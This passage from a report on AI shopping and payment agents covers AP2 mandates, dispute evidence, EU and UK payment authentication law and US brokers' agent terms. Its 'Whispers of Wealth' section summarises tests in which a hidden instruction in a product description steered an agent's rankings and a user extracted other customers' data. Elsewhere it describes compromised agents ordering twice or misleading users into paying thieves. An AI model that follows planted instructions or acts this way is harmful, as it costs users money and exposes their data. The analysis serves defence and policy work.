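The user consents through two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the payment method, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The payment companies therefore don't need to see what is in the basket.

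Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorises one basket and payment. Version 0.1 of AP2 used the terms "intent mandate" for the limits and "cart mandate" for the final basket.

### Running shoes with the user present

Suppose a user asks for running shoes that cost at most $120, delivered by Friday. The agent finds a pair for $109 plus $7 delivery. The shop creates and signs a record of the basket, with the product and the $116 total.

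The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which displays them. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both. Each mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed basket, so neither is valid for any other basket.

The agent then sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signature and issues a token for this payment. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandate, and confirms that the approved basket is the one it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket before taking the money. Finally, the shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

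In this version, no software has to enforce the $120 limit. The closed mandates record what the user approved, even if that is a $135 basket. The user has to notice that the basket exceeds the limit, so the trusted surface would be more useful if it also showed the original budget.

The surface must also show what the user is signing. In a sample request in AP2's documentation, the agent sends one block of data that defines the confirmation screen and another that contains the mandates. A surface that displayed the first without checking it against the second could repeat the failure at Bybit, where people approved one transaction and signed another. The signature covers both blocks, so a later investigation could find the mismatch, but the payment would already have gone through. AP2 makes the surface responsible for displaying the mandates' contents, so a careful developer would build the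 screen from the mandates.

### The same shoes with the user away

Suppose that on Monday no suitable pair costs less than $120, and the user wants the agent to keep looking. The agent must state its interpretation of the request, and the user must confirm it before leaving. The agent then translates the request into limits that software can check.

| User's request | Limit in the open mandates | What the check establishes |
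|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | One item from a list of product numbers | The basket contains one listed product |
| At most $120 | A total of no more than 12,000 cents | The whole payment, including delivery, is within budget |
| By Friday | A latest date for the payment | The payment is on time, but delivery may not be |
| No preference about shops | A list of permitted shops, or no limit | The shop is on the list, if there is one |

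This translation loses some of the meaning, since AP2 has no standard limit for a delivery date. Companies can define new kinds of limit, but a shop that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. The shop can then ask for the user to come back and approve the final basket, which makes it a purchase with the user present.

Programs can also misread the units of a payment limit. AP2 defines the maximum payment in whole cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company's program wrote a $120 limit as 120 and another company's program read that as cents, the limit would become $1.20 and the purchase would fail. The opposite mistake would be far more dangerous, because reading 12,000 cents as dollars would raise a $120 limit to $12,000.

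After the user approves the limits with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs the two open mandates. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so nobody else can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task, which here would be Friday.

On Wednesday night the price of a listed pair falls to $116, including delivery. The shop signs the basket as before, but now the agent signs the closed mandates with its key and presents them with the user's open mandates. The credential provider checks the amount and the recipient before it issues a token, and the shop checks the product.

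| Record | Who signs with the user present | Who signs with the user away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Shop | Shop | Shopping platform, before showing it to a user |
| Open checkout mandate | Not needed | User | Shop |
| Open payment mandate | Not needed | User | Credential provider, processor, sometimes card network |
| Closed checkout mandate | User | Agent | Shop |
| Closed payment mandate | User | Agent | Credential provider, processor, sometimes card network |
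| Receipts | Shop and processor | Shop and processor | Whoever settles a dispute |

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for the wider shopping process, requires the shopping platform to verify the shop's signature. Its rules for AP2 purchases also require the shop to refuse to complete an order that arrives without a checkout mandate.

AP2 allows two arrangements for what the table calls "User." In one, the user signs with a key tied to a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the agent's provider obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but a shop or bank then relies on the provider to report honestly what the user agreed to.

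### What remains for a dispute

If the shoes arrive and the user says they never asked for them, whoever handles the dispute can compare the two mandates and the two receipts. Recalculating the hash of the shop's basket shows whether both mandates refer to it, and the receipts show what the shop and processor accepted. If the user was away, the open mandates also show whether the product was on the list and the price was within the limit.

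The signature on a mandate proves what the surface signed, but not what its screen displayed or what the user read. AP2 therefore goes too far in saying that the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The mandates also leave out the user's conversation with the agent. If the user asked for wide shoes and the agent listed narrow ones, the evidence would contain only the agent's list and the user's approval of it.

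The user may also struggle to get the evidence. The shop or the agent's provider can supply the checkout mandate, but AP2 has no automatic way to request it and doesn't specify how long anyone must keep it. Either company might not want to produce a record that supports the user.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) makes the chain of signatures more precise by specifying three layers, each with its own lifetime. A credential provider vouches for the user's key for about a year. The user's approval lasts about 15 minutes for a final basket, or between 24 hours and 30 days for a set of limits. When the agent acts alone, its signatures on the final purchase last only about five minutes, which gives a thief little time to reuse them.

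In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises that this audit trail will help companies resolve disputes quickly and fairly. It should help them establish the facts, but neither specification determines who bears the loss. Mastercard explicitly excludes dispute resolution from Verifiable Intent, and whether a mandate satisfies European and British payment law is a separate question.

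### Failures that the signatures reveal

A changed price is the easiest failure to catch. If the shop raises the total from $116 to $119 after the user approves it, the new basket has a different hash, so the mandates no longer match. A dishonest shop might ignore the mismatch, but the payment mandate still authorises only $116, and the credential provider and processor check the amount separately.

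When the user is away, the credential provider also refuses a payment of $135, whatever the agent's reason. The agent can't change the limit without invalidating the user's signature.

The check on the product is weaker because only the shop has to make it. The payment companies see a hash of the basket, not its contents. If a dishonest shop sells the agent something that isn't on the list, the payment can go through, and the user has to raise a dispute to bring the mandates together.

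AP2 also only partly prevents an agent from buying twice. It forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for another basket unless the agent has a signed rejection of the earlier one. A compromised agent might ignore this rule and order from two shops, each of which would see a valid purchase. Credential providers, processors and card networks may reject the duplicate, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The agent's provider can reduce the risk by having ordinary code, which the language model can't influence, decide when to sign with the agent's key.

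### Failures that stay within the limits

Signatures can't show that the agent chose badly. For example, the agent might buy an uncomfortable pair of running shoes for $118 when a better pair costs $90. Every check would still succeed, because both pairs are on the list and under the limit.

Vague instructions cause errors earlier, when the agent turns "running shoes" into product numbers. It might include trail shoes for someone who runs on roads. Mastercard treats brand, colour and size as descriptive information, so software enforces the amount and the merchant, but nobody has to check those details against the purchase. In AP2, a product number can specify a size, but the agent still has to select the right number.

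The user sees a title beside each product number, but the shop compares only the numbers. The agent supplies both, so a misled agent could put a familiar title beside the number of a different shoe. The user would then unknowingly approve the wrong shoe, and the shop would accept it. A trusted surface could prevent this by looking up each number in the shop's catalogue.

An attacker who controls a product page might also steer the agent towards one seller. If this happens while the agent is drafting the list, the user may sign limits that already favour the attacker, perhaps permitting only one shop. For example, if 1,000 agents each bought a $118 pair instead of an equally suitable one for $90, their users would lose $28,000 in total, even though every mandate was valid.

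### Whispers of Wealth

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this kind of steering in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built their own AP2 shopping system with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model and agent toolkit. The system followed the procedure for a user who is present and used the mandate names from version 0.1. Four agents acted as the shopper's assistant, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider, all with invented data.

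Debi and colleagues tested the system with a user request for new outdoor basketball shoes in every run. In ten runs without an attack, it ranked relevant products first. They then hid an instruction in one product's description, and that product came first in all ten runs with the attack. In six of these, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is less clear how much the instruction changed the ranking.

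In a separate test, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data from the credential provider. The attack succeeded in two of ten runs, and the system made a partial attempt in three more. In a typical failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking again.

These results show that the attacks are possible but give little indication of how often they would work elsewhere. With ten runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 70% for the ranking attack and between about 3% and 56% for the data theft. The model is also old by late 2026. More importantly, Debi and colleagues counted the ranking attack as successful when the product came first, not when someone bought it. No real shopper saw the list or could reject the basket.

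Version 0.2 responds to the two attacks differently. It requires ordinary code to do all verification, even at a credential provider that uses a language model. A provider that applied this rule to customer records would check the user's identity in code before releasing them, so an attacker could not bypass the check by persuading the language model. Debi and colleagues also recommend keeping verification separate from the language model.

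Version 0.2 limits the damage from steering but doesn't prevent the steering itself. Its documentation lists "Manipulated Discovery" as a threat and gives two safeguards: the merchant's signature proves that the offer is genuine, and the limits in the mandate bound the loss. The signature doesn't help if the merchant planted the instruction. The limits help only when the user is away, because only then is there an open mandate to enforce. In the procedure that Debi and colleagues tested, the remaining safeguard is that the user can look at the basket and realise it should contain something else. A user who sees one plausible pair of shoes may not know that the agent pushed better ones down the list.

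### Can a person consent to a purchase in advance?

AP2's designers believe that a user can consent to a purchase without being present for it. Kaushik argues that users may consent beforehand and agents may act later, but that banks and regulators will still need to know what the user authorised. A mandate provides a lasting record of this, whereas a click leaves little trace of what the user wanted. Fourez likewise argues that the instruction has to become explicit once the user no longer presses "buy".

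Their case is stronger than it first appears, because people often approve requests carelessly, as Anthropic's testers did. Someone who sets a $120 limit on Monday can think it over, and software will enforce the limit on Wednesday night however tired the user is. If the mandate permits only one model in one size, the user has decided everything except the exact price and when to buy, so that consent is at least as meaningful as approving the purchase with a hurried click.

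The objection to approving limits in advance is that people can't foresee everything those limits permit. A user who allows 30 shoe models from five shops has approved up to 150 combinations, and probably hasn't considered most of them. Some shops may have poor return policies. Prices may fall during the week, so a limit that seemed tight on Monday allows an expensive choice by Thursday. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The budget is easy to check, but the agent could accept row 30 as "close" when the user meant row 5.

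Yan's study gives this objection some support, since setting rules beforehand stopped less overreach than reviewing every action, though it did not test mandates.

A mandate therefore means less the more choice it leaves to the agent. A useful test is whether the user would accept the worst purchase that the limits allow. The trusted surface could display that purchase, for example as "up to $120 for any of these 30 pairs, including six that you can't return". A user who wouldn't accept it can shorten the list or ask to approve the final basket.

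Repeat purchases are harder to foresee, because each one changes how much the next may cost. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget. The first three purchases fit, but the fourth could exceed the budget even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a limit for total spending, but applying it requires a running total, and companies that each see only some of the payments can't keep an accurate one. In September 2026 EMVCo, the technical standards body of the major card networks, published a draft framework for "Intent Services", which would let these companies share a running total.

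AP2's spending limit also covers the whole life of a mandate and does not reset each month, so the user in this example would have to sign a new $300 mandate every month. That is less convenient than signing once for the year, but it gives the user twelve chances to review what the agent bought and change the limits.

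## European and British law on approving payments

A signed mandate can prove what a user authorised, but European and British banks must also follow the law on how customers approve payments. Its central requirement is strong customer authentication, in which payers prove their identity with two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The EU introduced the requirement in its second Payment Services Directive, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

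The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets banks skip authentication when a payment is small, goes to a trusted recipient, repeats an earlier payment or appears low-risk. Europe has therefore had legal risk tiers for online payments since September 2019, years before AI agents began making purchases.

### Approval tied to an amount and a recipient

Article 5 sets out a rule called dynamic linking, under which the bank must show the payer the amount and the recipient. When the payer authenticates, the system generates a code that is valid only for that amount and that recipient. If a user approves a payment of €116 to a shoe shop and a compromised agent then raises the amount to €160 or substitutes a thief's account, the bank must reject the payment.

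The bank must also protect the information on the screen from tampering. This rule is meant to prevent failures like the false screen at Bybit. It makes the bank accountable for the screen's security but doesn't guarantee that the screen is secure.

Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. If the agent orders the wrong shoes from the approved shop at the approved price, or enters a stranger's delivery address, the authentication code is still valid. AP2's checkout mandate also covers the products.

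Two variations in Article 5 could help agents. When the final price of a card purchase is unknown, as at a hotel, the payer can approve a sum for the bank to hold, and the code is tied to that sum. A payer can also approve several payments at once, with a code tied to their total and to the named recipients. An agent that had filled baskets at four shops could in principle ask for one approval instead of four. In both cases, the user still has to know who will receive the money.

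### Payments that can skip authentication

Articles 13 to 18 contain the exemptions that matter most for agents.

| Exemption | Conditions | What can change without a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Small remote payments | At most €30 each, with a limit on the total or number since the last authentication | Amount and recipient |
| Trusted recipients | The payer has put the recipient on a list at the bank, and authenticates to change the list | Amount, with no maximum |
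| Recurring payments | Same amount and same recipient, and the payer authenticates the first payment | Only the date |
| Low-risk payments | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, and no warning signs | Amount and recipient |
| Corporate payment systems | A process closed to consumers that regulators accept as equally secure | Whatever the process allows |

Banks and other payment providers may apply these exemptions, but customers have no right to them. A bank may always ask for authentication, so an agent that shops overnight, when the customer may be asleep, can't count on an exemption.

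A provider may skip authentication for low-risk payments up to a maximum that depends on its fraud rate. This rate is the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, measured over 90 days. A provider with €500,000 of fraud in €1 billion of card payments has a rate of 0.05%, so it may skip authentication for card payments of up to €250.

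| Largest exempt payment | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers | Card fraud rate times largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 5 cents |

The last column is a rough estimate of the average fraud loss on the largest payment in each tier. All three amounts are below 25 cents, the assumed cost of asking someone in the earlier example of a wallet's approval threshold. The European limits are therefore broadly consistent with that calculation, although a provider's average fraud rate is not the chance that a particular payment is bad.

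The provider must also check each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware, an unfamiliar device or an abnormal location. If an agent runs in a data centre in another country, its purchases could easily look like fraud even when the user wants them.

If a provider's fraud rate stays above the permitted level for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption at that tier. Agents' wallets could usefully copy this rule, since a WAIaaS threshold stays where the owner set it, however many bad payments get through.

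### A run of small payments

Suppose an agent buys reports for €25 each and the bank relies on the exemption for small payments. The bank can limit either the total value or the number of payments since the user last authenticated. Read literally, both limits count only earlier payments. If the bank limits the total, earlier payments may not exceed €100. They come to exactly €100 before the fifth purchase, so the bank can allow it without authentication, but they come to €125 before the sixth, so the user must authenticate. If the bank limits the number, there may be no more than five earlier payments, so the user must authenticate at the seventh purchase.

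| Size of each payment | Payments before authentication, limit on total | Payments before authentication, limit on number |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 101 (€101) | 6 (€6) |
| €10 | 11 (€110) | 6 (€60) |
| €25 | 5 (€125) | 6 (€150) |
| €30 | 4 (€120) | 6 (€180) |

A bank that also counts the current payment would ask for approval one payment sooner. The limit on total spending suits an agent that makes many tiny purchases, because the limit on the number of payments would interrupt the agent after it had spent only a few euros.

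Either limit would quickly stop a theft by small payments, but each authentication resets the count. If the user approves one large, legitimate purchase every day, a compromised agent can start a new run of small payments after each approval.

The exemption for low-risk payments doesn't limit the combined value of successive payments. A bank with a good fraud record could exempt ten payments of €95 in a row, unless its monitoring detected the pattern. Customers' protection therefore depends on how well the bank monitors payments rather than on a limit they could look up.

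### Fraud with and without authentication

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to figures the European Banking Authority compiled with the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). The 2024 total was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud and cards for €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report on payment fraud*.

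Authenticated payments generally had lower fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, especially for cards. In the first half of 2023, fraud accounted for 0.031% of the value of card payments and 0.001% of the value of credit transfers, according to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*, which covers an earlier edition of the data. Card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the EEA, where European authentication rules may not apply.

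That tenfold gap probably exaggerates the effect of authentication, since foreign shops differ from European ones in other ways. Comparisons within Europe may understate the effect, because banks are supposed to exempt the payments that look safest. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that authentication reduces card fraud, but they don't measure by how much.

Fraudsters have adapted by targeting exempt payments or manipulating real customers into authenticating fraudulent ones, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. Two-factor authentication establishes who is approving a payment, but not whether that person understands it. A misled agent could cause the same problem by giving its user a convincing reason to approve a payment to a thief. The bank's screen would show the true recipient, but the user might trust the agent's explanation.

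### When the user approves each purchase

In the simplest lawful arrangement, the agent prepares the purchase and the user authenticates it. The bank's app shows the shop and the total, and the user approves with a fingerprint. Dynamic linking works as intended because the amount and the recipient are known.

Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026 and says it also needs the user's approval for every purchase, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). But approval inside an agent's app is not necessarily strong customer authentication. Unless an exemption applies, the bank still has to do its own check or have another company do it. The user could then face two requests for one purchase, and might check the second less carefully.

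### When the amount varies

A standing instruction is harder to fit into the rules. Suppose a user lets an agent buy groceries for up to €300 a month. The exemption for recurring payments doesn't apply because the amount changes each week. If the user always shops at the same supermarket, the bank can treat it as a trusted recipient. But that exemption has no maximum, so the bank could let through a €3,000 order without asking the user to approve it. To enforce the €300 limit, the user would need a spending cap from the agent's provider or a separate card with a low limit.

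The supermarket could also take the payments itself. The user would authenticate an agreement with the supermarket once, and the supermarket would then charge the card for each order. European regulators do not apply the authentication requirement to payments that only the merchant initiates, and many subscriptions with varying charges work this way. The argument for treating the grocery payments this way is weaker if the user's own agent chooses the groceries and places each order, because the payer's side then seems to be initiating the payment.

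Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* considers a broader route, in which the consumer authenticates once when setting up the agent and authorises it to act from then on. It leaves open whether this would be lawful. The text of Article 5 suggests it would not be for payments that have no exemption, because neither the amount nor the recipient is known when the consumer sets up the agent.

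In the AP2 running-shoe example, the user sets a spending limit but does not choose a shop, so the recipient is unknown. Only the exemptions for small payments and low-risk payments do not require a fixed recipient, and a €116 purchase is too large for the small-payment exemption. The bank could still use the low-risk exemption if its card fraud rate were no higher than 0.06% and it found no warning signs. The purchase might therefore be lawful without any new approval, but this would depend on the bank's fraud record, not on the user's signed mandate.

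Companies have another option in the exemption for corporate payment systems, which depends on the security of the whole process instead of on fixed amounts or recipients. A firm could ask its bank to build a system in which a policy engine checks the agent's payments. This seems a better fit than the consumer exemptions, but regulators would have to agree that the process was secure enough.

### Open banking and variable payments

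Britain is developing another way to handle varying amounts. Under open banking, a licensed company can start a payment directly from a customer's bank account with the customer's explicit consent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers Britain well placed to adopt payments by agents because this system already exists. Customers can also consent to variable recurring payments, whose amounts can vary within agreed limits. According to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the nine largest banks must already support these free of charge when customers move money between their own accounts, and a commercial scheme for other uses started in 2026.

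The Treasury proposes giving licensed companies a new right to lodge a mandate with a bank for a series of payments. The right might apply only to banks that offer current accounts, or to those above a certain size.

Open banking already lets a company make later payments under one consent, through variable recurring payments. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, is therefore too sweeping when it argues that open banking can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks because a person must click "approve". The criticism is fair for purchases like the running shoes, where the user hasn't chosen the shop.

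An agent's provider may need a licence to use this route, because starting payments from other people's bank accounts is normally a regulated business, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Ashurst, another law firm, says that European and British payment law recognises commercial agents who act for a payer but does not provide for AI in that role.

### When the agent has the user's credentials

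Some users may give an agent their banking password and access to the phone or mailbox that receives security codes. The agent can then supply both authentication factors. The bank records a valid authentication, although the user may never have seen the payment.

Giving an agent both factors defeats the purpose of the rules. A password is supposed to be something only the payer knows, and the two factors must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one doesn't also get the other. An attacker who controls an agent that holds both can approve any payment the bank would accept from the user. Dynamic linking wouldn't help, because the agent would read the amount and the recipient in the user's place.

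AP2 avoids shared passwords by giving the agent its own key. A signature made with that key can show that the agent acted under a mandate, but the Delegated Regulation doesn't mention such keys, so the signature doesn't obviously count as authentication by the payer.

### Who bears the loss

Under the EU directive and its British equivalent, a payment is unauthorised if the payer didn't consent to it, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. A customer whose card or login was stolen may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in Britain, but must bear all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with the credentials. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough.

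If the bank chose not to require strong customer authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. Exemptions therefore save customers time, while the industry bears the risk.

These rules work well when a thief steals a card but are less clear when the user appointed the agent that made the payment. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons says the central difficulty is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it. His colleague David Tilbury notes that no guidance exists on how to allocate liability when an AI agent is involved.

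| What happened | Where the user probably stands | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the card without involving the agent | The bank refunds the payment | Little |
| The agent buys a poor product within its limits | The user authorised the payment | Whether the agent's provider owes compensation |
| The agent pays €135 despite a €120 limit | Entitled to a refund if the payment counts as unauthorised | Whether the agent's action binds the user |
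| Hidden instructions lead the agent to pay a thief within its limits | Weaker claim to a refund | Whether consent to the limits covers this payment |
| The agent uses the user's own password and codes | At risk of losing the refund | Whether sharing them was grossly negligent |

The user can argue that they consented to pay only €120, not €135. The bank can reply that the user chose the agent and gave it the means to pay, and that people are often bound by what their agents appear to have authority to do. The user has the better argument if the bank could see the signed limit and ignored it. If the user typed the limit into a chat that the bank never saw, the bank has a stronger case, and the user would more naturally claim against the agent's provider.

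Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer to another British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme is designed for fraud that deceives a person, so it isn't clear how it applies when a fraudster deceives an agent and its user knows nothing about the payment.

Consumer law can also help, without anyone having to settle who authorised the payment. In both the EU and Britain, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, though they sometimes have to pay return postage. The buyer could therefore return the unwanted boots. This right doesn't cover concert tickets for a fixed date, so an agent that buys tickets needs tighter limits than one that buys shoes at the same price.

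### How liability affects the number of approvals

Mills predicts that a firm that cannot pass on losses caused by another company's agent will demand its own confirmation from the customer at every step. This seems likely, because a bank that uses an exemption accepts more of the loss. Uncertainty about liability could therefore lead to so many requests that people stop reading them.

The fraud rates could have a similar effect. Suppose agents make €50 million of the €1 billion in card payments at the bank with a 0.05% fraud rate, and 0.4% of that €50 million later counts as unauthorised. This adds €200,000 to the bank's €500,000 of fraud and raises the rate to 0.07%. After two such quarters, the bank could skip authentication only for low-risk card payments of up to €100, instead of €250. All its customers, including those who have never used an agent, would face more authentication requests.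 If the same payments counted as authorised mistakes, the rate wouldn't change, but the users would bear more of the losses.

Lawyers and banks disagree about how the law should respond to payments made by AI agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues in *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* that authentication rules designed for payments initiated by people don't suit agents that make many payments, and it expects new rules on consent and liability. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, also wants clarity but warns against introducing more regulation or guidance too early. Freshfields (2026) discusses contracts in which companies share the risk. Such contracts can divide a loss between a bank and an agent's developer, but they can't remove a consumer's legal right to a refund.

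A rule on who pays when an agent exceeds its limit would remove much of the uncertainty without prescribing how agents must work. The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which kinds of agent people will use, but the question of who pays arises with any kind. The longer it stays open, the more reason cautious banks have to refuse agents or ask for approval of everything.

### The EU's new regulation

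The EU is replacing much of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025, and HM Treasury still described it as provisional in July 2026. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, the regulation would apply 18 months after it enters into force. If the final text keeps that delay, the current rules will govern most agents' payments until at least early 2028.

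The original proposal would give payers an unconditional right to a refund within eight weeks for card payments initiated by a merchant, as they already have for euro direct debits. If the shop initiated the payments under the grocery instruction, this right would be valuable protection against an agent's mistakes, but shops would bear more risk.

Sources disagree on how far the reform deals with agents. Mills writes that the EU is addressing agents' authorisation through its AI Act and the accompanying third Payment Services Directive. But Ashurst found that the draft directive mentioned AI only once, as a tool for preventing fraud. Ashurst's reading is more specific, so general rules on consent and authentication will probably have to cover agents without naming them.

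### Britain's plan to replace detailed rules

The British Treasury, by contrast, has committed to revoking the authentication provisions in its payment regulations so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes. It says the current standards reduced fraud but created burdensome friction for customers. In its consultation of 14 July 2026, it asked how the law, including the provisions on consent, authentication and liability, should change to support payments by agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* (2026).

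Britain removed its £100 limit on contactless payments in early 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Regulation Roadmap Q1 2026*. Providers can now set their own limits if they control fraud well enough.

An outcomes-based rule could let a bank accept one carefully authenticated mandate and then check later purchases against it. The mandate would specify a maximum amount and a set of shops instead of one price and one shop. This would be less predictable for developers, who can now read the exact conditions for a €30 payment, because each bank might set different conditions under a general duty to prevent fraud. Britain could reduce this problem by keeping dynamic linking as the default and specifying what a mandate must contain to replace it.

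The Treasury has also given banks more time to intervene. They may delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer and need time to contact the customer. This resembles the delay tier in an agent's wallet, but the bank imposes the delay because it suspects fraud, not because the amount passed a threshold.

Payments in stablecoins are largely outside these protections. HM Treasury says Britain doesn't currently regulate stablecoins for payment transactions. It plans to cover those issued in Britain, and possibly some from countries whose rules it recognises. Other foreign stablecoins would come under cryptoasset rules. Under this plan, the rights of someone in Britain whose agent makes a mistaken payment could depend on where the stablecoin's issuer is based.

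### Mills's five levels of delegation

Mills uses five levels to describe how people's roles change as they delegate more to AI. The last column shows how the current authentication rules apply to each level.

| Person's role | Example in the review | Authentication of a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI explains an account's features | The person pays and authenticates as usual |
| Collaborator | AI and the person compare savings products together | As usual |
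| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | As usual |
| Approver | AI prepares a transfer for approval | The person authenticates the amount and recipient |
| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review | Each payment needs an exemption or a standing arrangement |

Almost all of the legal difficulty lies between the last two levels. Mills says the payments rulebook assumes a human approver and isn't ready for an agent that approves payments under authority given in advance.

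The levels describe a person's role in a task, so one agent can operate at several levels. A user might observe its €20 purchases and approve those above €200. Mills expects finance to develop this way, with more automation for routine, easily reversed actions and stronger controls for valuable ones.

Mills recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. Each agent would need a valid instruction, a link to a verified identity, and a mandate that states its scope, its limits and how the user can revoke it. He prefers to develop these standards through open finance, which extends the sharing of bank data to products such as pensions and insurance, but concedes that open finance may mature more slowly than AI. That delay would be a serious drawback for payments, where agents are already in use.

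### The FCA's guidance of November 2026

The FCA said in October that it would work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations in the meantime.

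The Paypers reports that, under the guidance, financial firms should prepare for customers who use agents. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

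The guidance therefore leaves the decision to each bank. One might accept agents' payments of up to £100 while another refuses them all. Refusing may raise questions under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. Freshfields asks whether this obliges firms to accommodate autonomous payments if their customers want them. The duty probably doesn't force a bank to accept every agent, but a bank that refused even well-limited mandates might need to explain why.

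Responsibility stays with regulated firms and their senior managers even if another company supplies the AI. The FCA expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are and to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that the FCA also told consumers to check what protection they would have if something went wrong. This advice is sensible but hard to follow while lawyers can't say who would pay.

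Few British consumers seem ready to let AI make purchases for them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a survey, cited by a forum of British regulators, in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People also worried much more about an unauthorised payment they couldn't undo than about a bad recommendation.

Their caution may fade as agents become familiar, and a software update can suddenly change what an agent can do. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises companies to reassess an agent when an update lets it take new actions or reduces human oversight. If Muse began to buy groceries within a monthly limit instead of asking each time, its users would move from approver to observer, and Meta would need an exemption or a standing arrangement that their banks would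 accept.

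## American brokers and banks: customer limits and liability

The United States has no general legal requirement like strong customer authentication, so whether a person approves an agent's trade depends mostly on the broker's product and contract. In 2026, Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull offered AI trading to ordinary customers. The comparison site Finder reviewed their terms and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

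These services are still small. The Information reports that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, while the company had 27.7 million customers in total. Some customers seemed to use their agents more for research than for trading.

### Approving a trade, a strategy or only the connection

Robinhood's own agents ask the customer to review each trade unless the customer turns approvals off, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Customers can also connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing its approval feature for outside agents, and that customers who didn't have it yet had to rely on the agent to request approval. Under the *Cortex Agreement*,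 Robinhood's separate Cortex assistant can fill in an order, but only the customer can submit it.

With Coinbase for Agents, which is separate from the company's crypto wallets for agents, the approval step can depend on the AI app. In Coinbase's tests, Claude's web version showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately. Coinbase does also support confirmation cards in ChatGPT. A customer who switches apps could lose an approval step without changing any Coinbase settings.

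With Webull's hosted service, the agent can only create an order instruction, which has no effect until the customer confirms it in Webull's own phone app or desktop program. Webull also offers software that runs on the customer's computer and lets the agent place orders directly, though the company recommends reviewing those orders first.

Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the AI turns a customer's typed request into confirmation screens for recurring or conditional transactions, which can include trades and money transfers. After the customer confirms this strategy, Public does not notify them before each transaction or wait for further approval.

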